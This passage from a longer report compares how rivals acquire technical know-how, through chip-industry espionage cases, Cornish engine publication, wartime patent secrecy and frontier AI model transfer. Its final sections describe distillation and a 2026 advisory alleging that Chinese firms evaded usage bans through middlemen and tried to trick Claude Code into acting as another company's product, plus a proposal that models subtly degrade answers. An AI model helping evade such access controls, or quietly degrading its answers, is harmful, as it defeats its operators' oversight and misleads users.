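SMIC's next advance owed much to Liang Mong-song, who had been one of TSMC's most senior research managers. He left TSMC in 2008, reportedly because the company had passed him over for promotion. Zafar's *SMIC & Chinese Pursuit of Latest 5nm Chip Process Will Be Gutted* says that Liang officially joined Samsung in 2011 and that Samsung then jumped directly from 28-nanometer to 14-nanometer chips. According to DIGITIMES, he reportedly played a key role in helping Samsung reach that generation before TSMC,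 which won Samsung orders from Apple.

TSMC sued Liang but failed to convince the court that he had actively leaked secrets to Samsung. The court still barred him from working there before 2016. By then Samsung was already making the chips. Samsung had excellent researchers and factories of its own, so this looks like leapfrogging. Samsung's lead was short, and TSMC alone made the main chip for Apple's next iPhone.

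In 2017 Liang moved to SMIC, and about 200 engineers came with him. In a resignation letter that circulated in December 2020, he wrote that he had led more than 2,000 engineers through five generations of technology, from 28 to 7 nanometers, in about three years, and that an average company would take more than ten. He was defending his record during a quarrel with the board, so he had reason to make it sound impressive. Fortune (2020) reported that SMIC's Shanghai shares fell by as much as 9.8 percent on the news. Liang ultimately stayed at SMIC.

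Hiring Liang gave SMIC expertise that it couldn't get from the TSMC documents. A document describes one process at one date, while an experienced manager can adapt to different machines, train other people and work on generations that didn't exist when he left his old employer. Hiring is also usually legal, and courts find it hard to separate an engineer's general skill from a former employer's secrets. But the new employer can lose the manager's knowledge if he leaves, which probably explains some of the fall in SMIC's shares.

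However, SMIC's hiring of Liang can't fully explain its 7-nanometer process. The analysis company TechInsights took apart one of the first chips and said it looked like "a close copy" of TSMC's process, according to *SMIC shipping 7nm ICs* (2022). Liang had left TSMC about ten years before TSMC put that process into production. The resemblance could have come from more recent employees, from taking apart TSMC's chips or from stolen documents, and no court is known to have examined the question.

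### Micron, UMC and Fujian Jinhua

The second dispute concerned DRAM, the main working memory in computers and phones. Fujian Jinhua, a state-owned Chinese company, was building a DRAM factory and had arranged for UMC, a Taiwanese chipmaker, to develop the technology. UMC hired engineers from the Taiwanese branch of Micron, an American memory company, and one of them brought confidential files with him.

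In 2018 the US Justice Department charged UMC, Jinhua and several engineers with conspiring to steal Micron's secrets, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaker defeats US DOJ espionage charges*. UMC pleaded guilty to trade secret theft in 2020 and paid a $60 million fine. But in February 2024, after a non-jury trial, a federal judge found Jinhua not guilty because prosecutors had failed to prove that it misappropriated Micron's data. The United States had won many convictions of individuals in such cases but had rarely prosecuted Chinese companies in its courts, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese chip maker cleared of spying charges in US criminal trade secrets*.

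The case had done most of its damage to Jinhua before the acquittal. In 2018 the US government also put the company on a trade blacklist, which cut it off from American equipment and software. UMC stopped work on the project within days. Jinhua had no memory products before the affair and never became a significant producer, so the theft did little to reduce its lag behind Micron.

### Samsung's recipe and CXMT

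ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) did much better. SamMobile (2025) reports that local governments and chip designers invested in CXMT when it was founded in 2016, and that it soon hired a former Samsung department head to lead development. Samsung had just become the first company to make 18-nanometer DRAM, after spending 1.6 trillion won (well over $1 billion) on the process.

South Korean prosecutors say CXMT's development chief drew up a timetable called Project Hefei in about August 2016. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaker CXMT allegedly used a written roadmap to steal Samsung DRAM*, the company planned to get Samsung's recipe by September, hire key engineers by October, finish its research by July 2017 and start making 10,000 wafers a month by August 2018.

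CXMT's first chip-making recipe was poor. Then Park, an engineer who had worked on Samsung's 18-nanometer process, joined the company. Investigators found that Park had copied information about the process by hand onto 12 notebook pages. The Korean journalist 채 (2026) reports in *"100% 삼성 것"... 중국 유명 반도체회사, 이런 식으로 제품 만들고 있다* that CXMT then quickly completed its 615-step recipe and hardly changed the order of the steps afterward.

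The CXMT case allows a rare comparison of hired staff and stolen documents inside one company. CXMT already employed people from Samsung and had tried to reconstruct the process from their memories. The stolen notes seem to have supplied what they couldn't remember. But Park, who brought the notes, also understood the process, and they might have been much less useful coming from a spy without that experience.

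Much of this account comes from a former Samsung manager named Jeon, who planned CXMT's spending on equipment. In 2018 CXMT ordered all the machines for a production line at once, for 1.5 trillion won. Jeon testified that no company would do this without a recipe that was certain to work, and that he was "100 percent" sure the recipe was Samsung's. He testified while appealing a seven-year sentence, after denying the charges throughout his first trial, so he had reason to show remorse. The photographs of Samsung's recipe that investigators found on a server in 2022 are more direct evidence. Most of the other defendants say they didn't know about a stolen recipe and developed the process from their own experience.

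If Jeon is right, the recipe made it less risky for CXMT to spend heavily early on, as the verified bomb design had for the Soviet Union.

The Korean cases are still going on. In December 2025 prosecutors indicted ten people (Reuters, *S. Korea Charges 10 with Leaking DRAM Technology to China's CXMT*). The prosecutors said CXMT had also obtained technology from SK Hynix, another Korean memory company, through a supplier. A court sentenced Jeon in April 2026, and he admitted guilt at his appeal that September. An appeals court had sentenced Kim, CXMT's first development chief, to six years in prison, but the Supreme Court sent his case back in February 2026 because the lower court hadn't ruled separately on acquiring, using and passing on the secrets. Park is a fugitive in China.

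CXMT began mass production of 18-nanometer DRAM in 2023, seven years after Samsung developed it and five years later than Project Hefei had planned. It had been selling a slightly less advanced 19-nanometer chip since about 2019. Prosecutors argue that the recipe let CXMT skip much of the trial and error. That is plausible, but CXMT evidently still had to spend years improving its yield. Prosecutors also estimate that the leak cost Samsung 5 trillion won in sales in 2024. That figure depends on how much CXMT could have sold without the recipe, which nobody knows.

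### The extreme-ultraviolet machine

The fourth effort is to copy the extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that chipmakers use to print the finest patterns. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells them, and each costs about $250 million. The machine fires lasers at molten tin 50,000 times a second to produce the light, then focuses it with mirrors that take months to make. ASML has never sold one to a customer in China.

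In Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025), two people with knowledge of the project said a laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype EUV chip-making machine in early 2025. Former ASML engineers built it by reverse engineering ASML's machines. It produced EUV light but had not made any working chips. The government wanted the machine to produce chips by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

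The engineers' knowledge was the most important thing China obtained. Without it, the same sources said, reverse engineering would have been nearly impossible. Recruiters favored recently retired, Chinese-born staff and offered signing bonuses starting at 3 million to 5 million yuan. Some recruits received identity cards with false names and recognized former colleagues who were also using false names. The project also salvaged parts from older ASML machines and bought others through intermediaries.

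About 100 recent graduates take components apart and reassemble them while a camera films each desk. This is a sensible way to teach tacit knowledge and record some of it. Huawei, the electronics company that coordinates much of the work, keeps its teams isolated from each other. This protects the secret but makes it harder for one team to use what another has learned.

ASML says it has taken successful legal action over stolen secrets, but Reuters couldn't determine whether anyone had sued or prosecuted its former employees in China's lithography program. Even winning in court may not achieve much. In a 2019 case, ASML won $845 million from a former engineer, who declared bankruptcy and still operates in Beijing with government support.

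ASML had its first prototype in 2001, and its machines produced their first commercial chips in 2019. China's prototype came in 2025, 24 years after ASML's. If China makes working chips in 2030, the lag will have fallen to about 11 years, and China will have covered in five years what took ASML 18. These milestones don't match exactly, since making a few working chips is easier than commercial production. China also knows that the method works and can study the result, as the Soviets could after Hiroshima.

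The optics are the main obstacle. ASML gets its mirrors from the German company Zeiss, and examining a mirror, like examining a turbine blade, reveals little about how to make one. As of August 2026 the prototype had still made no chips (James, *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, 2026). In October a Shanghai start-up showed a separate 15-watt light source (Tom's Hardware, *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*), compared with 250 watts or more in ASML's commercial machines. The start-up expects mass production in three to five years (InternetUA, *Китай ще на крок ближче до чипової незалежності*, 2026).

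China is further along with the previous technology, deep-ultraviolet (DUV) lithography. *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* (Potkin, July 2026) reported that a state-owned company in Shanghai had begun making the most advanced type of DUV machine. The company planned to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, while ASML makes about 130 a year. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that the best-known Chinese model still uses Zeiss lenses, although Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML.

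### How far behind China is

The names of chip generations no longer correspond to the size of any part, so the number of transistors per square millimeter is a better way to compare them. SMIC's newest process, N+3, has about 113 million, compared with about 108 million for TSMC's N6 process from 2020. The table uses the approximate dates when each company first mass-produced each generation.

| Product | Leader | Chinese company | Time lag |
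|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm logic | TSMC, 2004 | SMIC, 2006 | 2 years |
| 28 nm logic | TSMC, 2011 | SMIC, 2015 | 4 years |
| 14 nm logic | Samsung, 2015 | SMIC, 2019 | 4 to 5 years |
| 7 nm logic, small Bitcoin-mining chip | TSMC, 2018 | SMIC, 2021 | 3 years |
| 7 nm logic, large phone chip | TSMC, 2018 | SMIC, 2023 | 5 years |
| Logic as dense as TSMC's N6 | TSMC, 2020 | SMIC, 2025 | 5 years |
| 18 nm DRAM | Samsung, 2016 | CXMT, 2023 | 7 years |
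| DRAM two generations later, known as 1z | Samsung, 2019 | CXMT, 2025 | 5 to 6 years |

SMIC's lag in logic chips grew, shrank under Liang and then grew again. The smallest lag partly overstates SMIC's progress, because it is based on a Bitcoin-mining chip, which needs little memory and tests a process less severely than a phone chip does. SMIC still hasn't matched the TSMC 5-nanometer process that Huawei was using in its phones in 2020. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) found SMIC's N+3 process significantly less dense than TSMC's 5-nanometer one, so the lag at the frontier is at least six years. In memory, CXMT has gained a year or two.

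The performance gap is also wide. Ahmad and Wagner found that Huawei's N+3 phone chip performed about as well as Android flagships from three years earlier. One of Apple's low-power processor cores did 20 percent more work on 1 watt than Huawei's fastest core did on 4.5 watts, making it over five times as efficient. Some of that difference comes from Apple's better chip design.

### Theft, subsidy, purchases and export controls

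Chinese chipmakers received secrets, state money, foreign machines and foreign engineers during the same years, so no one can say exactly how much each contributed. Comparing Jinhua with CXMT suggests that machines were essential. Both companies started in 2016 with government money and drew on engineers who had worked for a leading memory company. In 2018 Jinhua lost access to American equipment, while CXMT placed its 1.5-trillion-won order. CXMT now has about 10 percent of the world DRAM market. It may also have had better information and managers, but even excellent manufacturing secrets would have been of little use without machines.

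Most of the machines were bought legally. When SMIC's 7-nanometer chips became public knowledge in 2022, SemiAnalysis' *China’s SMIC Is Shipping 7nm Foundry ASICs* pointed out that the US Commerce Department had granted export licenses despite its own restrictions on equipment for such chips. Chinese customers still accounted for about 16 percent of ASML's sales in the first half of 2026.

Subsidies paid for much of the hiring. CXMT offered Korean engineers at least twice their previous pay after tax, and prosecutors say some received three to five times their Samsung salaries. State support also lets a factory keep running while its yield is too low to make a profit, and engineers learn to raise the yield by running the factory. But Samsung was not a subsidized newcomer when it overtook TSMC with Liang's help, so hiring can work without a state program.

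Export controls have made SMIC's chips more expensive and harder to produce. SMIC can't buy EUV machines, so it has to print its finest layers with DUV light and then divide each line into four, using extra steps that create more chances for error. TSMC's N6 process divides each line only into two, at a looser spacing. The controls are probably much of the reason SMIC has fallen further behind since 2021, though each new generation is also harder for everyone. Reuters' sources on the EUV project agreed that restrictions had slowed China for years.

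The same controls gave Chinese companies a stronger reason to copy, since a company that can buy an ASML machine has little reason to spend years imitating one. Until late 2020 Huawei was one of TSMC's largest customers and had little need for SMIC. After the United States cut Huawei off from TSMC, it became the demanding customer that SMIC had lacked, and by late 2023 it was selling phones with SMIC's 7-nanometer chips. Huawei now also funds Chinese lithography companies and gets factories to try their machines. China already wanted its own chip industry and had set up a national investment fund in 2014, so the controls strengthened an existing policy.

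The controls also changed how know-how spreads inside China. Ahmad and Wagner report that the government has made SMIC license its two latest processes to Hua Hong, a domestic competitor. Knowledge that one company gained through hiring or copying can now help others that stole nothing themselves.

There is little sign that copying has displaced SMIC's own research. Its earlier 7-nanometer process, N+2, is said to be a close copy of TSMC's. Its newer process, N+3, has several features that TSMC's N6 lacks, including electrical contacts placed directly over the active part of the transistor to save space. SMIC's engineers had to develop their own methods once they couldn't use the same machines as TSMC.

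### Steps and surprises

Chinese chipmaking has progressed quickly at times, but not in large jumps. TSMC took about seven years to get from 28 to 7 nanometers, and SMIC took about six. Most of SMIC's gain came between 2019 and 2021, when its lag behind TSMC fell by one or two years, far below the ten-year threshold for a discontinuity.

CXMT's acquisition of the recipe comes closest to a single large theft. The company's knowledge of the process seems to have improved enormously within months, but its factories still had to install machines and raise their yield, so the improvement reached the market over several years. In chip manufacturing, even a sudden theft is likely to increase output gradually.

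Outsiders were often surprised anyway. In July 2022 TechInsights' discovery of SMIC's 7-nanometer chip caused an outcry, although the chip had been on sale for a year. Clarke wrote in *Misplaced outrage over near-7nm SMIC chip* that people in the industry had fully expected it, because they had long known that customers were submitting designs for the process. Anyone who read Liang's letter could have predicted the chip almost to the month, because he had written 19 months before the discovery that development was complete and that trial production would begin in April 2021.

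The Chinese DUV machines caused a similar shock. ASML's shares fell more than 7 percent on the first report, and *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) contrasted the news with a forecast the AI Futures Project had made a month before. But that forecast was for commercial-scale production, so five machines that still need testing don't refute it. One of the companies involved had been testing a prototype since 2025.

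The EUV prototype was better hidden. In April 2025 ASML's chief executive said that China would need "many, many years" to develop the technology, although the Shenzhen machine was already producing light. He may still be right about usable machines. Secrecy hid the project's progress, but the project still had the unsolved mirror problem that ASML would have expected.

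## Open publication and imposed secrecy compared

The espionage cases can't show how quickly a rival would have caught up if the leader had published its know-how, or how the leader would have done if nothing had leaked. Three other episodes offer some evidence on these questions: mines in Cornwall shared their engine designs from 1811, the US government kept thousands of inventions secret during the Second World War, and an American company restricted access to human gene sequences for up to two years.

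### Cornwall's published engines

Cornish copper and tin mines pumped out water with steam engines that burned coal brought by sea from Wales. In 1769 James Watt patented an engine that did about twice as much work per bushel of coal as the best earlier ones. Nuvolari (2001), in *Collective Invention during the British Industrial Revolution*, describes how Watt and his partner, Matthew Boulton, charged mine owners a third of their savings on coal. Boulton and Watt also refused to license the invention to Cornish engineers who wanted to improve it.

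When James Watt's steam engine patent expired in 1800, Cornish mine owners saved on royalties but neglected their engines. Progress resumed only after 1811, when a group of mine managers began to publish *Lean's Engine Reporter*, a monthly account of each engine's design, operation and performance. At about the same time, Richard Trevithick built a Cornish engine that used high-pressure steam. He didn't patent it, so other engineers could copy it.

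The reports measured an engine's duty, the number of pounds of water it could lift one foot by burning a bushel of coal. Watt's best engines had improved by only about 1 percent a year, from a duty of 21.6 million in 1776 to 27 million in 1798. Watt inspected the 1798 engine and called it perfect. The best engine of 1813 was no better, but over the next 25 years the best duty rose an average of 4.7 percent a year. Ordinary engines improved too. Grace's Guide, a reference site on British industrial history, gives an average duty of about 17 million in 1798. The average was 19.3 million in 1812 and 48.7 million in 1838.

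In the table, the time lag is the number of years since an engine had first reached that year's average.

| Year | Average duty (millions) | Best duty (millions) | Performance gap (millions) | Time lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1813 | 19.5 | 26.4 | 6.9 | 37 years |
| 1820 | 28.7 | 41.3 | 12.6 | 6 years |
| 1826 | 30.5 | 45.2 | 14.7 | 12 years |
| 1828 | 37.1 | 76.8 | 39.7 | 11 years |
| 1830 | 43.3 | 78.0 | 34.7 | 6 years |
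| 1838 | 48.7 | 84.2 | 35.5 | 11 years |

The average rose fairly smoothly, but the best engine improved in steps. Its duty reached 41.6 million in 1817, hardly changed for nine years and then rose by 70 percent between 1826 and 1828. The likely cause of this rise is better insulation, which the Cornish engineer Samuel Grose developed. Pole (1844), in *A Treatise on the Cornish Pumping Engine*, dates its use on an engine at the Wheal Towan mine to 1827 and 1828, and says the rest of the county then adopted it.

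At the growth rate of the previous 13 years, that two-year rise would have taken nearly 13 years. The discontinuity was therefore about 11 years, just over AI Impacts' ten-year threshold, although neither year's rise would pass it alone. Openness evidently doesn't prevent jumps, but it can help others catch up after one. By 1829 the average duty was 37 percent higher than in 1826.

The performance gap between the best and the average engine grew fivefold despite publication, but the time lag fell from 37 years to between 6 and 12. Part of that fall was recovery from the years of neglect.

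One engine gives unusually good evidence that the reports helped. A Boulton and Watt engine at the Stray Park mine had a duty of 16 million when the reports began and 32 million about three years later. Since it was the same machine, its operators had presumably learned to run and maintain it better. The reports' effect on the whole district is harder to isolate, because high-pressure steam arrived at almost the same time. Copper mining was also expanding, so the mines were building many new engines on which to try ideas. Nuvolari's *Data for engineering design* dates the end of the rapid progress to about 1846, even though the reports continued until 1904.

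### Why the mines shared

Nuvolari sees the Cornish engine as a case of collective invention, an idea that the economic historian Robert Allen proposed in 1983. In collective invention, rival firms freely release information about the design and performance of what they build, and each makes small improvements to the common design. Allen found this among ironmakers in Cleveland, in northern England, between 1850 and 1875. When a taller or hotter blast furnace saved fuel, competitors learned the details from engineering papers, visits and conversations, and the next firm to build a furnace made it slightly taller or hotter still.

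Sharing made sense in Cornwall for several reasons. No theory could predict whether a change to an engine would help, so engineers needed to compare many engines. Investors usually owned shares in several mines and profited when the whole district improved. Engineers worked from one contract to the next, and a good published record won them customers. Rival governments seldom have such common interests, so a hostile state is unlikely to publish in return when its rival does.

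Cornish engineers had also come to dislike patents. Up to 1812 they took out 9.4 percent of British steam engine patents, but their share fell to 0.9 percent from 1813 to 1852, when they led the country in fuel efficiency. When Arthur Woolf tried to charge royalties on an engine he had patented, most mines waited until the patent expired.

Evidence from other industries is mixed. In the early nineteenth century, Lyon's silk weavers shared new techniques, while their London rivals relied on patents and secrecy. The London industry eventually collapsed, though Britain's removal of its duties on French silk in 1860 also hurt it. Birmingham's metal trades relied on patents and secrecy too, but they were among the most inventive in the country.

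### Readers outside Cornwall

Publication did not spread the Cornish engine evenly. Nuvolari and Verspagen (2009), in *Technical choice, innovation, and British steam engineering, 1800–50*, found that engineers elsewhere discussed its fuel savings immediately, but that Lancashire, a center of the cotton industry, mostly kept Watt's low-pressure design. One possible reason is the price of coal. A high-pressure engine cost more to buy, so it was worth having only if coal cost more than

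threshold price = extra purchase cost × (interest rate + depreciation rate) ÷ coal saved per year

Coal was much cheaper in Lancashire than in Cornwall. A reader may ignore a published design because it doesn't suit local conditions such as the price of coal, so a gap in efficiency doesn't always mean that the less efficient side has failed to learn.

Some readers also didn't believe the figures. In 1838 the engineer G. H. Palmer used a mistaken theory of heat to calculate that no steam engine could exceed a duty of 44 million, when the reported duty of the best Cornish engines was almost twice that. But that year the East London Waterworks bought a second-hand Cornish engine for £7,600, with a penalty if it failed to average 90 million over twelve months.

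Coal was expensive in France, and a scientific journal there reprinted the Cornish reports. By 1824 France had about 300 of Woolf's engines and was ahead of Lancashire in adopting high-pressure steam, although Britain still had far more steam power overall. Publication doesn't fully explain this adoption, because Woolf's former partner, Humphrey Edwards, had moved to France and introduced the engine there.

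### Wartime secrecy orders

In July 1940 the US Congress allowed the Patent Office to order that an invention be kept secret if publishing it might harm national defense. The inventor couldn't appeal, received no patent while the order lasted and, from 1941, risked two years in prison for disobeying. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, estimates that officials issued about 11,200 orders during the war, covering roughly one application in 25. In a few fields, including radar and cryptography, the orders covered more than half of applications at the peak.

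Gross found 8,475 of these applications in government archives, and 6,353 of them had become patents by 1979. He left out the Manhattan Project's patents, most of which stayed secret after the war. His comparison group was other patents from the same field and year, including 13,131 that officials had reviewed but not made secret.

A direct comparison would be misleading, because officials had picked out the more important inventions. Gross used the fact that the government lifted nearly all the orders at once, on November 30, 1945. Inventions from early in the war had therefore been secret for longer than those from the end. In simplified form, he calculated

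effect of longer secrecy = (secret − open, filed in 1940) − (secret − open, filed in 1945)

A secrecy order delayed the average patent filed in 1940 by about two and a half years, but caused no measurable delay for the average patent filed in 1945.

Among companies without contracts from the government's wartime research office, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15 percent more likely to be cited later than those filed in 1940. Patent examiners added most citations in this period, so a citation mainly shows that someone later invented something closely related. The difference appeared among inventions three or four years later and then faded, which suggests that secrecy delayed a generation of follow-on work but did not cause people to forget the original ideas.

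Gross found no clear effect of secrecy when he combined all companies, or on a patent's chance of becoming highly cited. He also found no clear effect for the research office's contractors, who could ask permission to share secret inventions with trusted firms. That is some evidence that sharing within a closed group avoids part of the harm from secrecy, but the contractors also had a guaranteed customer, which may help explain the result.

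The orders changed what companies worked on. The results imply that a company whose wartime applications in a field were all made secret was about 27 percentage points less likely to patent in that field in 1946–1950 than a company with almost no secret applications there. Among companies with fewer than 20 prewar patents, the difference was 67 points. Some companies may have kept inventing without applying for patents. Gross thinks it more likely that research really fell, because large companies could have switched to trade secrets more easily, yet their patenting changed less.

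Secrecy also kept products off the market. About 10 percent of new chemical terms from open patents appeared in the catalogs of Du Pont, the largest American chemical company. Almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 editions, but the difference had disappeared by 1949.

Gross tested whether secrets leaked anyway by tracing 1,143 new words from the titles of wartime patents through later patents and millions of scanned books. Until 1945, other writers used words from the secret patents no more than words from open ones. Use of the words from the secret patents jumped when the government lifted the secrecy orders. The sudden release of a backlog therefore produced a step, at least in vocabulary, as expected from the worked example of a leader that begins to publish.

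This test shows that little reached the public, but it can't detect spying, because a foreign agent who copied a radar design would have had no reason to publish it. The war's best-known leak, from the Manhattan Project, is outside the sample.

### The genes Celera sequenced first

Heidi Williams (2013), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, studied a milder restriction. Around 2000 the American company Celera was racing the publicly funded Human Genome Project to sequence the human genome. The public project put its results online for anyone to use, while Celera charged companies for its data and stopped users from passing it on. Celera's restrictions lasted two years at most, because they no longer had any effect once the public project had sequenced the same genes, which it had done by 2003.

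Williams estimated that Celera's restrictions reduced later research and product development on the affected genes by 20 to 30 percent. The effect was still visible in 2009, six years after the sequences became public. The public project may have started with the more interesting genes, which would exaggerate the difference, so she also followed the same genes over time as they became free to use.

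In later work, Williams and Bhaven Sampat found that ordinary gene patents had no important effect on follow-on research. A patent application makes the gene's sequence public, while Celera's contracts restricted access to its sequences. Together, the two findings suggest that access to knowledge may matter more than ownership, at least in genetics.

### Gaps between rivals and total progress

All three episodes suggest that openness helps a field advance faster, though the evidence from Cornwall is weaker because so much else was changing. They don't settle whether openness narrows or widens the gap between rivals. Secrecy can slow the leader's research as well as the rival's, so it widens the lead, measured as a ratio, only if it reduces the rival's growth rate more. Gross measured part of the leader's loss, but none of these studies measured the rival's.

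Secrecy can also widen gaps between companies within the leading country. The wartime orders hurt small companies more than large ones, and Gross notes that established firms may benefit when secrecy slows their challengers.

Publication can also widen some gaps while narrowing others, because readers differ in absorptive capacity. Suppose a leader starts at 100 and two followers start at 60, but only one follower has the experts and factories to use what it reads. With made-up growth figures, the result after a few years might be:

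| Policy | Leader | Strong reader | Weak reader | Leader's gap over strong reader | Leader's gap over weak reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | 120 | 72 | 72 | 48 | 48 |
| Publication | 150 | 120 | 80 | 30 | 70 |

Publication helps every program, but those less able to use what they read fall further behind. Similarly, American engineers made better use of a Soviet physicist's published radar theory than his own country did. A leader that publishes may therefore lose part of its lead over its strongest rival while extending its lead over everyone else.

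Neither these studies nor Glitz and Meyersson's study of East Germany compares theft with publication of the same technology. The Soviet bomb program comes close to such a comparison, but it used the Smyth Report and the spies' papers at the same time, so historians can't measure their effects separately. A proper test would need similar recipients, some of which stole a body of knowledge while others read it openly. The secret patents Gross studied could provide part of that test if foreign archives showed which ones spies had copied. Researchers could then compare how quickly foreign industries used the stolen inventions with how quickly they used similar ones that they first read about after November 1945.

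## Frontier AI models since 2023

Rivals acquire know-how about the most capable AI models through both publication and covert transfer. Outsiders can test each new model the day it is released, so they can measure the lag between rivals far more precisely than they could for Soviet computers or Chinese jet engines. According to an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States. The closest foreign followers are Chinese companies, many of which let anyone download their model weights.

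### Papers, weights, staff and documents

Published papers gave all these companies a common starting point. In 2017, Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind most of today's language models. The American leaders have since become more secretive. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, its design and the data used to train it. Chinese companies became more open, and in January 2025 DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model and a paper on how it had trained R1 to reason. American companies could read the paper, so the leaders got some of their rivals' ideas while keeping their own secret.

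Releasing a model's weights gives rivals a finished model. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, distinguishes open-weight models from open-source ones, which also come with training data and code. A rival with enough chips can run an open-weight model or train it further, but must itself work out how to build the next one.

A model's weights can also leak. In February 2023 Meta announced its LLaMA models and gave the weights to researchers who applied. About a week later, someone posted a download link on the forum 4chan, and hobbyists were soon running the smaller versions on laptops. Anyone could download the weights, so no single rival gained an advantage. OpenAI released the much stronger GPT-4 less than two weeks after the leak. That July Meta released the next version, Llama 2, for anyone to download.

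Staff moves have had larger effects, at least within the United States. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ahead of every other public model in December 2026. Anthropic also had five years of its own research and a lot of money, so this looks more like leapfrogging than copying. Less evidence suggests that China's progress depends on hiring from American companies. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) found that more than half of DeepSeek's researchers had never left China to study or work.

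The best-documented theft of AI secrets was by Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. Between May 2022 and April 2023 he copied more than 2,000 confidential pages to a personal account, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). The pages described the chips and software in the data centers where Google trains its large models. While still at Google, Ding negotiated to become chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and then founded another, Zhisuan. He told investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

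A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors hadn't shown that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). He upheld the trade secret convictions, though he found the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). On September 1 he sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). Ding is appealing. In October the US government imposed sanctions on Zhisuan and on a Chinese investment firm and its funds.

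The theft probably did little to narrow any gap. Reports of the case describe Ding's plans and pitches but no working supercomputer. Zhisuan would have needed engineers who could adapt Google's software and a factory that could make its chips.

| Route | Example | What the rival gets | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published paper | DeepSeek on R1, 2025 | A method that works | Engineers, data and chips |
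| Open weights | Llama 2, 2023 | A finished model | Chips, and its own way to improve the model |
| Leaked weights | LLaMA, 2023 | A finished model, against the owner's wishes | The same |
| Staff | The founders of Anthropic, 2021 | Judgement about what is worth trying | Money, chips and time |
| Stolen documents | Google's data center files, 2022–23 | Plans for one company's systems | Factories, and people who can adapt the plans |
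| Distillation | Claude, allegedly, for several Chinese models | Examples of good answers | A strong model of its own to train |

### How distillation works

A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. Its developer first trains it on trillions of tokens of ordinary text, then uses much smaller stages of training to teach it to follow instructions, write software and reason through problems. A company that distills a rival's model usually does so in these later stages.

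The company writes questions on the subjects it wants its own model, the student, to learn. It sends them to the rival's model, the teacher, and stores the answers. It then discards the bad ones, for instance by running any computer code to see whether it works. Finally it trains the student to predict the remaining answers, by reducing

loss = −Σ ln P(next token of the teacher's answer, given the question and the answer so far)

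where P is the probability that the student gives to the token the teacher actually wrote. A token to which the student gave a 10 percent chance adds 2.3 to the loss, and one to which it gave 90 percent adds only 0.1.

The student can learn in this way from solutions that the teacher's developer obtained through expensive trial and error. DeepSeek measured the benefit in its 2025 paper on R1, using R1 as the teacher, a much smaller Alibaba model as the student, and about 800,000 examples. On a hard American mathematics competition, R1 solved 79.8 percent of the problems and the student 72.6 percent. DeepSeek also trained the same small model without a teacher, by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and gets a reward for correct answers. That version solved only 47 percent.

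A model trained on another model's answers tends to remain weaker than the original because the answers cover only part of what the original can do. The company training it also sees only the text, and many developers hide most of their models' reasoning. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues trained small models on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output. People who compared the answers thought these models were about as good as ChatGPT, but the models had mostly learned its style and had closed almost none of the gap on tasks that the examples didn't cover. The researchers concluded that a better underlying model would help more than further imitation, which is similar to Cohen and Levinthal's point about absorptive capacity.

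A student model can sometimes outperform its teacher model on tasks with answers that a computer can check. Suppose the teacher solves a problem 60 percent of the time. If the company training the student asks the teacher four times and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one correct answer is 1 − 0.4⁴, or 97 percent. A student trained only on the correct answers may therefore become more reliable than the teacher. Real attempts aren't independent, because a model tends to fail repeatedly on the same problems, so the gain is usually smaller.

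Reinforcement learning can improve a distilled model further. In February 2025, researchers at Berkeley used it to raise the score of DeepSeek's smallest distilled student on the same competition problems from 28.8 to 43.1 percent. Distillation and reinforcement learning seem to work best together, since the student learns from the teacher how to attempt a problem and then improves by practicing on problems for which it has no answer from the teacher.

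### The advisory of September 2026

On September 8, 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), alleges that the companies have extracted billions of tokens in millions of exchanges with Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. It calls distillation the "critical core" of the companies' AI development rather than a supplement to it.

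The agencies accept distillation as a legitimate technique but complain that the companies broke the American developers' terms of use and hid what they were doing. According to the advisory, the companies sent requests through middlemen known as "transfer stations" to get around bans on Chinese users. They also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. MiniMax used Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, to write its own software, and tried to trick the tool into operating as though it were a MiniMax product. If these accounts are right, the distillation was covert transfer, whether or not a court would call it theft.

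The advisory also recommends that American companies subtly worsen their answers to suspected distillers, a tactic that resembles the CIA's use of altered chips. It adds that the Chinese companies already have ways of checking for this.

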